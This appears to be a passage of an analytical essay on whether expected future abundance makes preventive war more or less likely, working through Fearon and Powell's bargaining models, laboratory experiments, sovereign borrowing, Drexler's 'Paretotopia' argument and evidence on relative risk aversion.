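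Higher stakes could also lead to war through miscalculation. Powell describes the trade-off a state faces when it doesn't know how strong or determined its rival is. A generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves the state with less if the rival accepts. The best offer usually carries some risk of war.

Whether a state would take bigger risks for a bigger prize depends on what it is unsure about. In one of Fearon's models, a state knows the odds of winning but not its rival's cost of fighting. Suppose the two dispute $100 and each is equally likely to win a war. War would cost the state making the demand $20 and its rival anything from $0 to $60, with every amount equally likely. The best demand is $70. A rival whose cost is below $20 will fight rather than accept it, so the chance of war is one in three.

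If the prize is $100,000 and the costs are the same, the best demand is $50,020 and the chance of war is still one in three. The state can get $50,000 without any risk, so it risks war only for the extra sum that its rival might pay to avoid one, and that sum hasn't changed. Higher stakes raise the risk only when the prize is very small. If the prize is $20, the state can demand at most the full $20, and the chance of war is one in six. The chance rises to one in three when the prize is $40 and stays there for larger prizes.

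The result is different if the state is unsure about its rival's strength. Suppose war costs each side $20, and the rival's chance of winning is equally likely to be 40 or 60 percent. With $100 at stake, even a strong rival would accept an offer of $40, which leaves the state with $60. If the state offers $20, a weak rival accepts and the state keeps $80, but a strong rival fights and the state can expect only $20 from the war. That averages $50, so the state offers $40 and avoids war.

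With $1,000 at stake, the safe offer leaves the state with $420 and the risky one with an average of $500. The state takes the risk, and the chance of war rises from zero to one half. If the cost of war also grew tenfold, to $200 for each side, the safe offer would again be better, leaving the state with $600 compared with an average of $500 from the risky one. Misjudging strength means misjudging a share of the prize, so the size of the mistake grows with the prize, while a fixed cost of war does not.

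Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 involves uncertainty of this kind. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria despite repeated Japanese offers to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

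It is uncertain how much this adds to the danger of preventive war. The laboratory experiments in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) separated the effects of private information from those of the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference while power was shifting. If that holds outside the laboratory, higher stakes with no increase in the damage from war are dangerous mainly because they make the declining state more willing to attack a rival whose strength it knows.

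## When the future grows and the present does not

Forecasts of abundance usually concern later years. A government that expects its economy to grow a thousandfold has no more to hand over this year than it had before the forecast. The amount to be divided grows in later years but stays the same today, so growth no longer multiplies every term in the calculation.

Powell's model needs one change to cover this case. Let today's pie be worth 1 and every later pie λ. In today's terms, the later pies together are then worth

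L = λδ/(1 − δ).

If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of every pie, which comes to

(1 − p)(1 − d)(1 + L).

If it waits, it gets at most the whole of today's pie and the part of each later one that the rising state could not secure by force:

1 + L[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)].

The declining state attacks when fighting is worth more, which happens when

L[Δ(1 − d) − d] > 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

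The right side is what the state gives up today by fighting, since it could have had the whole pie. The bracket on the left is its net gain from each later pie, which is what it keeps by fighting at today's odds minus what the war destroys. A richer future raises L and changes no other term.

Suppose p is 0.3, Δ is 0.3, d is 0.2 and δ is 0.9.

| Today's pie | Each later pie | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
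|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 5.68 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 10.64 | 10.36 | Fight |
| 2 | 2 | 11.2 | 11.36 | Wait |

Doubling the later pies but not today's causes a war. If today's pie doubles too, there is no war, even though the total prize is slightly larger.

### Only today's pie can buy peace

A war gives the declining state an average of 0.56 of every pie. Peace gives it all of today's pie and 0.52 of each later one. By waiting, the state gains 0.44 of a pie today and loses 0.04 of every pie after that. When all the pies are the same size, the later ones are together worth nine of today's, so the loss comes to 0.36 and waiting is better. If the later pies double in size, the loss becomes 0.72 while the gain is still 0.44, so war is better.

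The rising state would concede more to avoid this war, because fighting now is worth 4.56 to it and peace on these terms is worth 8.64. The declining state is 0.28 short of what it needs to accept peace. But the rising state is already giving up the whole of today's pie, and nobody would believe a promise to leave its rival more than 0.52 of later pies.

The rising state can't get around this limit by handing over a mine or a factory that will produce some of the future wealth, because it could demand the asset back once it was stronger. The exception is a transfer that also changes the odds of a war, as in the old practice of compensation that Fearon describes.

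### How much a richer future can do

If Δ(1 − d) is no larger than d, the declining state gains nothing from the later pies by fighting, and no value of λ can cause a war. In the example, if the rising state's chance of winning will increase by only 0.2 and later pies are a thousand times as large as today's, fighting is worth about 5,041 to the declining state. Waiting is worth up to 5,401, because war would destroy more of the later pies' value than the state would lose by declining.

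Even when growth pushes toward war, it can lower the required shift only to the level for very patient states, which is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of everything. How far the required shift can fall depends on how patient the states were to begin with.

| Size of later pies (λ) | Shift needed for war, δ = 0.9 | Shift needed for war, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | no shift is large enough |
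| 2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the more patient states, a forecast of a thousandfold increase in future wealth lowers the smallest shift in power that would lead them to fight from 0.31 to 0.25. The less patient states would not fight over any shift without that forecast, but with it they can go to war over a fairly moderate shift.

When the shift takes many years, the timing of the boom also matters. Take the ten-year shift from 0.3 to 0.8 discussed earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a war that destroys a fifth of everything. If the pie stays the same size every year, war is worth 5.6 pies to the declining state and waiting is worth about 7.4, so it has no reason to attack. If every pie after the first ten is five times as large, war is worth 13.4 and waiting at most 12.8, so it attacks. But if the boom starts next year, war is worth about 26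 and waiting about 33, so it waits, because it will still be strong enough to collect most of the new wealth for several years.

A boom is most dangerous if it arrives after the shift in power is complete. An earlier boom gives the rising state more income with which to compensate the declining state. By the same reasoning, a temporary rise in current income should favor peace, which researchers can test with data on income shocks.

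The relevant damage here is to the later pies. In the original example with doubled later pies, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of today's pie but a quarter of each later one, perhaps because it would set back the technology behind the boom. Fighting is then worth 10.01, and waiting is worth up to 10.9. The extra five percentage points of damage are enough to prevent war, however large the later pies become.

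### Growth works like patience

Growth is rarely a single jump. If each pie is larger than the one before by a fraction g, a pie t periods away has grown by a factor of (1 + g)ᵗ, and the states give it a weight of δᵗ. They therefore behave as if the pies were constant and their discount factor were δ(1 + g). This effective discount factor must be below 1 for the stream of pies to have a finite value. With δ at 0.9 and growth of 5 percent a period, it is 0.945. In the example, growth of about 2 percent a period is enough to cause the war.

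This equivalence matters because researchers have studied patience much more than growth. Political scientists call the weight of future dealings the "shadow of the future", and many expect a longer shadow to help cooperation. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that it can do the opposite. In their model of conflict over time, the two sides waste more when they value the future more, and also when resources can grow faster. The two sides cannot settle in this model, so the waste is the effort they put into competing. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) added the choice between war and settlement in a model with a limited number of periods, and found that war became more likely as the two sides valued the future more.

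The more hopeful view comes from games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by cheating. Suppose two players earn 3 each per round if they cooperate. A player who cheats earns 5 in that round, but cooperation then ends and both earn 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. If δ is 0.4, the later rounds are together worth two thirds of the current one, so cheating is the better choice. If the payoffs in later rounds double, cooperating is better. A richer future helps cooperation here for the same reason that it can cause a preventive war. In both cases, the players give up a little now to get something larger later.

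The choice that protects the future is different in war than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a cheated partner can still retaliate. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that a side eliminated in a war cannot punish anyone afterward, so the threat of future punishment does not hold the winner back and war becomes an investment in a better position.

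Rewards and punishments between two states at peace cannot push the rising state below what it could get by fighting. The calculation above already assumes the best peace for the declining state, in which the rising state gets exactly that much and the declining state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. With the later pies doubled, the declining state can claim 10.64 by force now and the rising state can claim 8.64 by force later. These claims total 19.28, but the whole stream is worth only 19.

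In less extreme cases, patience can favor either peace or conflict. In a 2009 draft of their paper, McBride and Skaperdas allow that the same two sides might end up in either open conflict or a peace enforced by threats. They argue that the conflict strategies are simpler and more robust, and that nobody should presume that placing more weight on the future favors peace.

### Experiments with longer futures

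It is very hard to measure how much a real government cares about the future. In a laboratory, an experimenter can vary the chance that a game will continue. For a player who wants to maximize average earnings, that chance has the same effect as a discount factor.

Tingley ran an experiment based on Fearon's model of preventive war. In each round, the rising player offered the other player a share of a one-point prize. If the other player refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for that round and every later one. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 after that. Half of the 72 students played a version in which the chance of another round was 0.3, and the other half played one in which it was 0.7.

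With the low chance of continuing, the lottery is worth 0.8 points to the declining player in the first round, and waiting can be worth up to 1.07. The rising player should offer 0.73, and the declining player should accept. With the high chance, the lottery is worth 2.13 and waiting is worth at most 1.56, so the declining player should refuse even an offer of the whole first prize.

With the low chance of continuing, the declining player should wait even if fighting is free, because the lottery would then be worth 1 and waiting would be worth up to 1.13. So although a longer game also spreads the fixed cost of fighting over more rounds, which could cause more conflict by itself, that doesn't explain the predicted difference.

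Each student played everyone else in the session once and then did so again. The table shows how often players refused the first offer.

| Offers | Chance of continuing 0.3 | Chance of continuing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

The evidence is weak when all offers are counted. The refusal rates over the whole experiment were 58 and 53 percent, and the difference appears only the second time through, where it falls just short of the usual standard of significance. The difference is much clearer for generous offers, which are the ones that, in theory, players should treat differently. In the shorter game, where the chance of continuing was low, the average offer was only 0.56 the first time through and 0.63 the second, well below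 the predicted 0.73. Players in both versions nearly always refused offers below half, so some of the conflict in the shorter game was probably a reaction to low offers.

The results also fall far short of the theory's prediction that players would never refuse in one version and always refuse in the other. Still, experience moved the players toward the prediction. In a survey afterward, those who had played the longer game said they would need a higher first offer to accept.

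McBride and Skaperdas ran a simpler experiment with 72 students at UCLA, in which power did not shift. Two players competed for 100 points a round, and each paid 30 points for arms. They could split the prize and keep paying for arms every round. If either chose conflict, 30 points of that round's prize were destroyed, a coin toss decided who got everything from then on, and neither paid for arms again. The instructions used neutral words, so the students chose between "split" and "flip."

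| Chance of continuing | Average earnings from settling | Average earnings from conflict | Choices of conflict | Pairs in which both settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Conflict leaves each player an average of 15 points worse off in the first round and 30 points better off in each later one, so it gives a higher expected total when the chance of continuing is above one third. The students' choices changed sharply as that chance rose from 0 to 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.75, the advantage of conflict grew from 15 points to 75, but the share of students choosing it barely changed.

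The three chances of continuing came from an earlier experiment, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), which used repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In that experiment, a higher chance of continuing made players less likely to take advantage of each other. Giving the future more weight therefore had opposite effects in the two games, as the theory predicts.

Abbink and colleagues found that repeated interaction made preventive wars less likely. This seems to conflict with Tingley's results, but repetition can mean different things. In Tingley's game, a fight settles who owns every later prize. If two players instead know they will meet in a new contest however this one ends, they can reward restraint and punish aggression, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A war that leaves the loser able to recover may be closer to this second kind of repetition.

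Tingley, like McBride and Skaperdas, varied how much weight the future carried. A forecast of abundance instead makes the future prizes larger, but in Fearon's model this distinction makes little difference. In theory, Tingley could have caused the same switch to war by leaving the chance of continuing at 0.3 and making the later prizes more than about 2.6 times as large as the first.

In the game that McBride and Skaperdas used, making future prizes larger has a different effect from giving the future more weight. If the later prizes doubled and the fee for arms stayed at 30, settling would be worth 70 points in each later round and conflict 100 on average, so the difference would still be 30. Larger later prizes would make conflict more attractive only if they led the two sides to spend more on arms, which could easily happen. In an extension of the model where both sides choose their arms,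 their spending rises in proportion to the discounted value of what they could win. If conflict destroys half of the first prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles that spending.

Dong and Huang's planned experiment comes closer to testing size, because the predicted change from peace to war depends on the second pot growing much more than the first. If both pots had grown by the same percentage to reach the same total, peace would have stayed slightly better than fighting. But in their design, closer integration also speeds up the shift in power, so a rise in conflict would not show that the larger second pot caused it.

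### Borrowing against future wealth

All of this assumes that the rising state can pay only with what exists today. People who expect to become rich can usually borrow, and a state might do the same. *War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, describes the rising state as short of cash but, in a sense, not insolvent. In one of their examples, a war costs half of one year's pie and the rising state will soon have an even chance of winning. It could then secure the equivalent of about nine of today's pies by fighting. If it could borrow against that, it would have far more to offer than the usual models allow.

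In the example with doubled later pies, the rising state needs another 0.28 to pay off its rival. Its later share is worth 8.64, so it could borrow the money and repay the lender with about 3 percent of that share. Even if the later pies became a thousand times as large, repayment would take only about 8 percent. With perfect lending, preventive war would disappear from this model, because the states would always have enough to share as long as fighting destroyed something.

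Krainin and his co-authors add a bond market to a model of preventive war and find that borrowing prevents some wars but not all. The rising state has to pay interest, and if the rate is high enough, it prefers to fight now. The shift in power may also fail to happen, which could leave the state unable to repay. Lenders who expect to get their money back only one time in ten will ask for ten times as much in return. An unlikely but large shift is therefore more dangerous than a likely, moderate one with the same expected size. Their example is a nuclear weapons program, which may have a small chance of success in any one period but a very large effect if it succeeds.

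Future wealth can be just as uncertain. A lender who doubted the predicted boom would charge more interest to cover the risk that it never came. A boom that everyone expected might also raise interest rates, since many other borrowers would want to spend some of their future income early.

The bigger difficulty is enforcement. The rising state's promise to repay a lender after the shift in power looks a lot like its promise to the declining state, which nobody would believe. Krainin and his co-authors assume that the rising state repays whenever it can. They suggest it might do so because it may want to borrow again for ordinary purposes or need credit to get through another shift in power.

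Those incentives are real and don't depend on any state's army, but they may be weaker when a state's income has just multiplied. Such a state may need much less foreign credit, although a larger economy could also have more uses for it. If the benefit of future borrowing doesn't grow along with the debt, a higher income forecast makes default more tempting.

The loan has to come from outside the group of potential enemies, from someone whom the rising state has other reasons to repay. The rising state would have no more reason to repay a loan from the declining state than to keep any other promise to it, and the same applies to loans from other states that could be drawn into the fighting. Krainin and colleagues show that potential enemies cannot always keep the peace by lending to each other, however they arrange the loans.

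Debt can also make war more likely. States often borrow to pay for their armies, and Slantchev (2012) argues in *Borrowed Power* that they are more likely to default after losing a war than after winning one or staying at peace. Peace then becomes the more expensive outcome for a state with large debts, and it may demand concessions that its opponent will not make. This effect may be small, because Krainin and his co-authors cite later work by Shea and Poast finding that defeated states seldom default. Still, a lender can't be sure that a rising state will use a loan to buy peace.

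Evidence on whether credit prevents wars has to be indirect because governments borrow for many purposes, and a loan for building roads can free up money for concessions to a rival. Researchers therefore look at interest rates. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), the published version of the same work, presents evidence from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 that higher interest rates on government debt made war more likely. The earlier draft mentions the collapse of American lending to Europe, from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929, as a possible example. Lenders may also raise rates because they already fear a war, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

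Even if the rising state is certain to repay, it may not be able to borrow enough. The declining state needs payment now, and a loan can only move resources that somebody already has. In the example, the required loan is 0.28 of today's pie if the later pies double, about 3 times today's pie if they become ten times as large, and about 360 times today's pie if they become a thousand times as large. Outside lenders might be able to supply the smallest of these loans but could hardly supply the largest. They could instead promise to pay the declining state in later years and collect the money from the rising state as it came in, but they would have to be able to make the rising state pay when it was at its strongest.

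## When extra wealth matters less and less

People usually value each extra dollar less as they get richer. A raise that would change a poor family's life means little to a billionaire. Similarly, a government that can count on an enormous fortune may see no point in risking it for a larger one. In most of the calculations so far, a state's second trillion dollars was worth as much to it as the first.

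Drexler based his hopeful view of abundance on this idea in his 2018 talk and in a 2024 essay with the same title. If two states each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. If the stock grows by half and the first state takes 90 percent of the new total, the second state's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15 of the original stock, so it has a strong reason to resist. If the stock grows a thousandfold and the first state again takes 90 percent, the second has 100 times the original stock, or 200 times its old holding.

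The first state also has less reason to take so much. If the total grows a thousandfold, half of it already brings the state most of the improvement it could hope for, so Drexler considers going from 50 to 90 percent relatively unimportant. Trying for 90 percent also creates conflict that a reasonably fair division would avoid. Given that risk, he argues, trying to take everything has a negative value, and a state does better to seek a division the others can accept. He calls the outcomes in which every party gains enormously "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

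Drexler's diagrams use logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. The table gives the utility gains for a state that starts with 0.5.

| Total after growth | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90 percent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 |

The extra 40 percent of the total accounts for more than half of the possible gain when the stock grows by half, but only 8 percent when it grows a thousandfold. The difference between the two shares is worth ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, in both cases, so a state choosing between them would want the larger share as much in the rich world as in the poor one.

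Drexler concedes the point in a footnote. He imagines someone who earns $100,000 a year and might go up to $200,000, and then the same person about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both differences the same value, but he expects most people to care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on someone's situation when they judge it. That may well be true, but then the thousandfold argument relies on something that logarithmic utility leaves out.

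### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Economists measure attitudes to gambles over percentages of wealth with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For a utility function u and wealth x, it is

R(x) = −x u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the value of a little more wealth and u″ is the rate at which that value changes. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, introduces measures of this kind by asking what sum a person would give up to avoid a small fair gamble. With logarithmic utility, R is 1 at every level of wealth. Someone with this utility would give up about half a percent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing a tenth of it, whether they owned $1,000 or $1 billion.

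Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed the theory in the 1960s. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) considers risks both in absolute amounts and as a proportion of total assets. Under the theory, multiplying wealth and stakes by the same factor leaves choices among gambles unchanged if and only if relative risk aversion is constant.

To see why, suppose that multiplying every outcome by a number k never changes a choice. Then u(kx) describes the same preferences as u(x). Preferences fix utility only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so

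u(kx) = a·u(x) + b,

where a and b may depend on k but not on x. Differentiating once gives k u′(kx) = a u′(x), and differentiating again gives k² u″(kx) = a u″(x). Dividing the second equation by the first and multiplying by −x gives R(kx) = R(x). This holds for every k, so R must be constant.

Conversely, if R is constant, multiplying wealth by k doesn't change any choice. Up to relabelling, the only functions with constant R are the logarithm and powers of wealth, and the multiplication just adds ln k to every logarithm or multiplies every power by the same factor.

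So diminishing returns don't break the cancellation by themselves. If a state with logarithmic utility becomes a thousand times richer, one more dollar matters a thousand times less to it, but it also has a thousand times as many dollars to win. Such a state can be extremely averse to risk, but its aversion doesn't depend on the overall scale of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if defeat would leave the state with nothing, it would never fight as long as peace left it something, whether the world was rich or poor.

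### A fallback that does not grow

What Drexler's argument needs is some quantity that stays put while the total grows. One candidate is the fallback.

Suppose the total grows from 1 to V. A state that holds 0.5 today can have half of V for certain or try to take 90 percent. If it fails, it keeps the 0.5 it already has but gets no part of the growth. Measured from that fallback, the sure half is worth ln V and a successful grab is worth ln(1.8V), so the state should gamble only if its chance of success is above

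ln V / ln(1.8V).

| Total after growth (V) | Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 0.5 | Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 10 percent of V | Utility proportional to wealth, loser keeps 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 73% | 29% |
| 10 | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 73% | 56% |

A failed grab leaves the state with 0.5 in both the poorest and the richest of these worlds. In the poorest it could have had 0.75, so the loss is small, but in the richest it could have had 500. If the loser instead keeps a tenth of whatever there is, a failed grab loses the state the same proportion of what it could have had at every level of wealth, and the chance of success it needs stays at 73 percent.

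The last column shows that a fixed fallback matters even without diminishing returns, although the effect is smaller and almost stops once the total has grown tenfold. As the prize grows, a fixed fallback discourages fighting because it makes up for a smaller share of the loss. A fixed cost of war has the opposite effect because it becomes smaller relative to the prize.

Whether a country's real fallback stays fixed depends on how the new wealth spreads. A victor might leave a defeated country its farms and factories but shut it out of the new technology, which is roughly the case in the first column. If cheap energy and medicine would reach the defeated country anyway, its fallback grows too, and gambling on war becomes more tempting than it would be if the victor shut it out.

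Drexler stresses that his argument is about a single decision that looks ahead to the whole expansion, and that a series of smaller decisions is different. If growth is 3.5 percent a year, about the usual rate for the world economy, a state that thinks only one year ahead and would keep its current holding if a grab failed risks only that year's growth. With logarithmic utility, the chance of success needed to make the grab worthwhile is less than 6 percent. A thousandfold expansion that governments don't foresee would therefore do little to restrain them along the way.

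### Wealth that stops mattering

Some desires are easy to satisfy completely, as Drexler also points out. If most of what a state wants is like that, its utility approaches a ceiling. A simple example is

u(x) = x/(x + 1),

which reaches half of its maximum at x = 1 and 99.9 percent of it at x = 999.

Suppose this time that a failed grab leaves the state with nothing. It should give up a guaranteed half of the total to try for 90 percent of it only if its chance of success is above 70 percent when V is 1, 93 percent when V is 10, and 99.9 percent when V is 1,000. In the richest case, half of the total has a utility of 0.998 and 90 percent has a utility of 0.999, so the gain is too small to justify more than a tiny risk.

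This function is closely related to the fixed fallback, because it equals 1 − 1/(x + 1). Someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 2 would have the same preferences if they owned one extra unit of wealth that no war could affect. As x grows, that unit matters less, and the person becomes more cautious.

Scale has to matter if utility has a ceiling and losing everything is only a finite loss, because no function with constant relative risk aversion has both properties. A ceiling alone doesn't make scale matter. The function −1/x approaches a ceiling, but its relative risk aversion is always 2. If a state with that utility would keep a tenth of the total after losing, it needs a 90 percent chance of success at every scale.

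Diminishing returns also change an earlier result about dangers to things whose value doesn't depend on V, such as the leaders' own lives. If a state values wealth in proportion to its amount, a large enough prize outweighs any such danger. Suppose a state could raise its share from half to 90 percent with certainty, but only by exposing its leaders to a personal danger that lowers utility by 0.1.

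| Utility function | Gain from the larger share, V = 1 | Gain from the larger share, V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 400 |
| ln x | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.14 | 0.0009 |

With the first two functions, the state accepts the danger in both the poor world and the rich one. With the third, it accepts the danger only in the poor world, which probably best matches the feeling that nobody would risk their life over a share of unlimited wealth.

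### What the declining state can count on

These thresholds all come from comparing a gamble with a guaranteed half of the total. A declining state may have no credible offer like this because of the commitment problem. Its choice depends on the share it expects to keep once its rival is stronger, and diminishing returns can make that share more attractive only if the state expects to keep something.

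The next table again uses the utility function x/(x + 1). It shows the minimum chance of success a declining state needs before it will fight for 90 percent of the total, if defeat would leave it with nothing.

| Total (V) | Peace brings half of V | Peace brings a tenth of V | Peace brings 0.5 at any V | Peace brings nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 19% | 70% | Any chance |
| 10 | 93% | 56% | 37% | Any chance |
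| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 33% | Any chance |

The second column supports Drexler's view most strongly. In a very rich world, leaving the declining state even a tenth of the total would be enough to keep the peace, provided that state could trust its rival to do so. In the third column, by contrast, a state that expects to keep only what it has now and gain none of the growth becomes more willing to fight as the future becomes more valuable, although the ceiling on its utility limits this effect.

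In the last column, the state has nothing to lose, so it fights if it has any chance of winning, however little it cares about great wealth. The same is true if the state will end up with a fixed fallback of 0.5 after either a defeat or years of peace, because losing a war then leaves it no worse off than peace.

How likely peace is to leave the declining state with nothing depends on how much the rising state later demands. In Powell's model, the rising state demands as much as it could expect from fighting, and the declining state keeps the rest. If the rising state's utility has a ceiling too, it has much less to gain from a war that it might lose. The table shows the smallest share of the future that the rising state would accept instead of fighting, if the future is a single prize and war destroys a fifth of it and leaves the loser with nothing.

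| Rising state's later chance of winning | Utility proportional to wealth, any V | Utility x/(x + 1), V = 1 | Utility x/(x + 1), V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 55% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 79% | 79% | 9% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If 1,000 units are at stake and a war would destroy a fifth of them, a rising state with an 80 percent chance of winning the remaining 800 would rather take 4 units for certain than fight. The declining state can therefore keep nearly everything. This protection disappears as the rising state becomes certain of victory. Even then, the declining state can keep the 200 units that a war would destroy, which would satisfy a state that cares little about having more.

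The declining state gets nothing from peace only if the rising state will be able to take everything without risk or damage. Delaney worries about a case close to this, in which a country is too powerful for anyone to hold it to a promise. Even then, the rising state might share, because with diminishing returns it would lose little by doing so. Giving up 100 of its 1,000 units would lower its utility by about 0.0001, so a slight concern for others or for its reputation could be enough. But the declining state would have to be confident, before the shift in power, that its rival's wants had a limit.

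### Status, power and wants without limit

More resources are always useful for some aims. A government that wants to spread its creed or settle space as widely as possible may value the last unit of resources as highly as the first. Its gain from taking 90 percent instead of half then grows with the total. Drexler's observation that some desires are satiable does not apply to these aims, and one such government is enough to make its rivals' fears reasonable.

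His point about information is more general. A design or software is non-rivalrous, meaning one side can use it without leaving less for the other. As more of what people value takes this form, they have fewer reasons to fight over it. This reduces how much of V the two sides have to divide, whatever their attitude to extra wealth.

Positional goods, such as the tallest building in the city or the largest economy in the world, are harder to share because their value comes from rank. If a state cares only about its share of the total, its utility does not depend on V, so growth does not change its calculation. Drexler replies that abundance could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft.

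This would satisfy people who want to keep their present places, but it doesn't help when two states both want first place, or when one is about to overtake the other. Suppose a state cares about both consumption and rank, so its utility is x/(x + 1) plus its share of the total, V. It can keep a sure half of the total or fight for 90 percent, and defeat would leave it with nothing. The chance of success it needs to justify fighting rises from 61 percent at V = 1 to 79 percent at V = 1,000. Without the concern for rank, the same growth raised it from 70 to 99.9 percent. Abundance still favors peace in this example, but once the desire for consumption is almost satisfied, further growth does nothing to satisfy the desire for rank.

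There is some evidence that large sums weaken people's insistence on a fair share. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything, so rejecting a positive offer means giving up money to avoid an unequal division. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reviews human experiments and finds that people reject fewer offers when the stakes are very high. Proposers seem to take some advantage of this, offering slightly smaller shares as the stakes grow. Unlike states, though, the players can't use what they win to threaten each other afterward.

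Drexler himself describes the desire for power over others as a remaining problem, and connects it with security. If wealth buys weapons and the outcome of a war depends on the ratio of forces, then a state's safety depends on its share of total wealth. A state that became a thousand times richer would be no safer if its rival still had ten times as much wealth.

Drexler answers that better technology could make defense effective enough to protect a state with far fewer resources than its neighbor. He has in mind systems that can only defend, so building them would not alarm anyone and set off an arms race. If a fixed amount of such equipment made a country safe, growth would eventually let even the poorer side afford it. This would also reduce the power shift itself, and with it the reason for preventive war. Drexler says the question needs more study, and much of his case depends on it.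 Without such defenses, a state might want a larger share of a vast total for safety, even if it had no other use for the wealth.

### What people do when the stakes are real

Several researchers have tested whether people's choices change when ordinary prizes are multiplied, though no experiment can offer a thousand times the world's wealth. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to make ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safe lottery four times and then switches to the risky one.

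The researchers then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest scale, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. If people had constant relative risk aversion over the prizes, they would switch lotteries at the same point at every scale.

| Scale of prizes | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | not tested |
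| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became much more cautious when the money was real. Of the 150 who faced real prizes at 20 times the original scale, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer. Only 19 people took part at 50 times and 18 at 90 times, so those averages are less certain.

The experiment was flawed because everyone made the low-stakes choices first. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, checked how much this mattered by giving some people only the larger prizes. The average coefficient of relative risk aversion was 0.37 for the original prizes. For prizes ten times as large, it was 0.74 among people who had already made the low-stakes choices and 0.57 among people who had not. So the effect of scale was real, but only a little over half as large as it had seemed. Holt and Laury responded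 in 2005 with a new experiment in which each group faced only one scale of prizes. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, but multiplying hypothetical prizes made almost no difference.

Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, raised the stakes much further by running their experiment in Kenya, where they could afford prizes worth several months of a student's income. In one problem, students chose between 100 shillings for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 500, an 89 percent chance of 100 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Only 14.8 percent took the sure payment. When the researchers multiplied the amounts by 100, 56 percent did.

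This is close to the choice in Drexler's argument, between a large fortune and a gamble on a larger one. Gneezy and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought that many people would not accept even a small risk of winning nothing for the chance to win a very large fortune instead of a large one. When the prizes were hypothetical but the same size, 47.8 percent of the students chose the sure payment, so people may be somewhat more cautious than they expect to be.

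These results can be reconciled with constant relative risk aversion, though they seem to contradict it, because the experimenters multiplied the prizes and left everything else that people owned unchanged. Someone with logarithmic utility who added $20 of their own money to each of Holt and Laury's prizes before comparing them would make 4, 6, 7 and 7 safe choices at the four scales, which is not far from the real averages. The $20 is a fallback that stays fixed as the prizes grow. It is about what people had earned from earlier tasks in the same sessions, but far less than most of them owned. Heinemann's *Measuring Risk Aversion and the Wealth Effect* (2005) shows how to estimate this background wealth from the same people's choices at low and high stakes, assuming that their relative risk aversion is constant.

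Studies of household savings come closer to measuring the effect of a change in total wealth. If relative risk aversion rose with wealth, people who became richer would hold a smaller share of their savings in risky assets such as stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, found that changes in wealth did not affect this share among American households. Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, found only a small and statistically insignificant response, and Breunig and Freestone (2019) could not reject constant relative risk aversion among Australian households.

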